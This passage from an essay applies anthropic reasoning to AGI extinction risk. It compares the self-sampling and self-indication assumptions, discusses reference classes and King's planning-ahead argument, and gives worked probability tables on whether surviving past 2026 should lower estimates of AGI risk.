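His main argument concerns two people, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have watched everyone on Earth die, so she can count their survival as evidence about the risk. Jack can know everything she knows about both planets. His only extra knowledge is that he is Jack, which is not evidence about how often volcanoes erupt. In the AGI example, a Martian who followed Earth's research would lower her probability for the high-risk view from 50% to 34%. It would be odd for us to agree with her on all the facts and stay at 50%.

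### Two rules about one's own existence

Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* tests the anthropic shadow against the two best-known rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if a possible world is picked according to its prior probability, and then you are picked at random from its observers. Under the self-indication assumption, a world's chance of being picked also rises with the number of observers in it, so your existence is evidence for a populous world.

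Taylor at first thought that self-sampling would support the shadow if only one world was inhabited. She then worked through an example in which the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. For people living after it, both rules gave odds of 90:1 in favour of the lower risk.

The same method works for AGI. The table assumes one inhabited planet, with as many people living after the end of 2026 as before it, unless AGI kills everyone by then.

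| What a person knows | High-risk view, self-sampling | High-risk view, self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about when they live | 50% | 43% |
| They live before the end of 2026 | 59% | 50% |
| They live after it | 34% | 34% |

Self-sampling gives 59% in the second row because people are more likely to find themselves early in history if history is short. This is the doomsday argument, a relative of Gott's argument from a random moment. It makes people more pessimistic before the deadline, so they have to change their minds more if they survive it, not less as the shadow would require.

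The rules can still disagree about future risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page about *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* considers a world that lasts at most three years and has a yearly extinction risk of either 1/2 or 1/10. An observer in the second year lowers the probability that the risk is 1/2 from 50% to 40% under self-sampling and to 36% under self-indication. The results differ because the observer doesn't know whether anyone will live in the third year. If the world can last only two years, both rules give 36%.

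### If there are many planets

The shadow is easier to defend if many planets have developed AI and all face the same risk. Half of these planets survive under the high-risk view, and 95% do under the low-risk view. Some observers therefore survive under both views, and the result depends on which observers you might have been, a group philosophers call the reference class.

| Assumption | Weight on the high-risk view after 2026 |
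|---|---|
| Self-indication | 34% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 41% |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after the deadline | 50% |

A reader commenting on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, another copy of Taylor's essay, pointed out that a reference class like the last one removes the update completely, because everyone in it lives on a planet that survived, whichever view is true. Taylor agreed but called that reference class an odd choice, partly because people who used it would still count any future cold war as evidence as usual.

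The class is also hard to define for AGI. It would have to include aliens at the same stage as us, perhaps seventy years after their equivalent of the Dartmouth workshop. Unless there is a reason to exclude everyone who lived earlier, the class behind the 50% figure seems chosen to fit the conclusion. The 41% figure is harder to dismiss, but it is still a substantial update.

The result also depends on the risk being the same on every planet. If half the planets were high-risk and half low-risk, most survivors would live on low-risk ones, and every row would give 34%. The compute needed for AGI may well be the same everywhere, but how carefully people build it surely varies.

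Thomas avoids choosing between these rules. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, and not worry about what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. He expects this to be controversial, and someone committed to self-sampling can reject it.

### Deciding before the danger comes

Christopher King argues in *Anthropically Blind* that people who discount their survival as evidence would not want to if they planned ahead. In his example, a player forecasts each toss of a coin, and a friend gets more cookies for more accurate forecasts. The coin is equally likely to be fair or to show "zero" every time. If it ever shows "one", the player dies, but the friend keeps the cookies.

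After seven zeros, a player who discounts survival still gives "one" a 25% chance on the next toss, while ordinary updating gives 1/258. Before the first toss, the player can work out that forecasting 1/258 after seven zeros would earn the friend the most cookies on average. A player who intended to discount survival would therefore want to stop their later self from doing it.

The AGI example works the same way. If the high-risk view is true in 100 imagined histories and the low-risk view is true in another 100, people survive in 50 of the first group and 95 of the second. The high-risk view is therefore true in 50 of the 145 histories with survivors, or 34%. Someone planning in 2000 would want survivors in 2026 to use that figure.

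One commenter objected that players can't learn anything useful from surviving a deadly game, because only survivors can use the information. The example was Russian roulette with an unknown number of chambers. King replied that a survivor at least learns that the gun has more than one chamber. The commenter agreed but thought a survivor learns nothing else. However, a player is more likely to survive a round with a hundred chambers than with two, so survival is evidence that the gun has more chambers, which matters to anyone deciding whether to play again.

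A better objection is that nobody can plan ahead for a danger that passed before they were born. King admits that this applies to him and the Cold War, though he thinks it would be unnatural to suppose that the risks changed at his birth. The objection is weaker for AGI, because most adults in 2026 can remember the years before GPT-3.

King also thinks that if dangerous projects kept failing through absurd coincidences, this would be evidence that something was protecting people. He calls this protector an "anthropic angel" and thinks that the more often it had saved people, the more they could trust it. AGI projects have failed because their systems weren't capable enough, not through absurd coincidences.

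Some people have nevertheless looked for signs of selection in the history of computing. *Quantum immortality* quotes the suggestion that if fatal AI needs a lot of computing power, survivors should be more likely to find themselves in worlds where cheap computing is scarce. But the largest training runs have grown enormously since GPT-3.

Taylor credits Michael Vassar with another way to check. A nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were very likely, most people would therefore live after one and find evidence of it. We might likewise expect highly dangerous AI to cause some disasters that kill many people but not everyone, and by late 2026 there had been none. Their absence is only weak evidence against a takeoff so abrupt that the first disaster would kill everyone.

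### Forecasts of AGI that people would survive

Even someone who accepts the shadow can apply it only to AGI that would have left no observers. Let F be the chance a forecast gave to AGI arriving by now, and d the share of those arrivals that would have left nobody alive today. Someone who discounts survival completely replaces the usual survival probability, 1 − F, with

(1 − F) / (1 − dF)

If d is zero, this is the ordinary rule. If d is one, AGI's absence has no effect. The results below are for Early, who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Late, who gave it a 10% chance.

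| Share of AGI arrivals that leave nobody | Onlooker's weight on Early |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| One in five | 38% |
| Four in five | 46% |
| All | 50% |

The shadow therefore gives a forecaster who thinks people would probably survive AGI almost no reason to discount its absence as evidence. The same is true for someone who expects a slow takeoff, even one that ends in extinction, because people would have time to observe it first. Even in the takeoffs of two or three years that are typical of Davidson's simulations, people would be alive to observe the takeoff for a while.

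Someone who discounts survival would also, oddly, favour a sudden takeoff that kills everyone over AGI that people survive more strongly the longer AGI failed to arrive. Suppose two views start out equally likely, and each implies a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. On the first, a sudden takeoff kills everyone, and on the second, people survive. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the odds between the views should stay the same, because its absence was equally likely on both. Someone who discounts survival counts the absence only against the second view, so their probability for the first rises from 50% to 67%.

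The shadow also doesn't weaken the evidence from AI's progress, because survivors could have seen AI stagnate instead. The month-long research project in the earlier example would therefore favour Early just as strongly for someone who ignored survival. Ćirković and colleagues make a similar exception for evidence from beyond Earth, such as exploding stars in other galaxies.

Such evidence can make people more worried even while they survive. A commenter on King's essay imagined several coins that kill the player only if they all show "one" on the same toss. With two coins, a player who has seen each show "one", but never both at once, knows that neither is stuck on "zero" and should put the chance of dying on the next toss at 1/4. King agreed, but noted that the calculation would be the same if the coins released a diamond instead of killing the player. AI may likewise be fatal only when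 one system combines several abilities. If so, people who see those abilities appear separately can reasonably become more worried, however many years they have survived.
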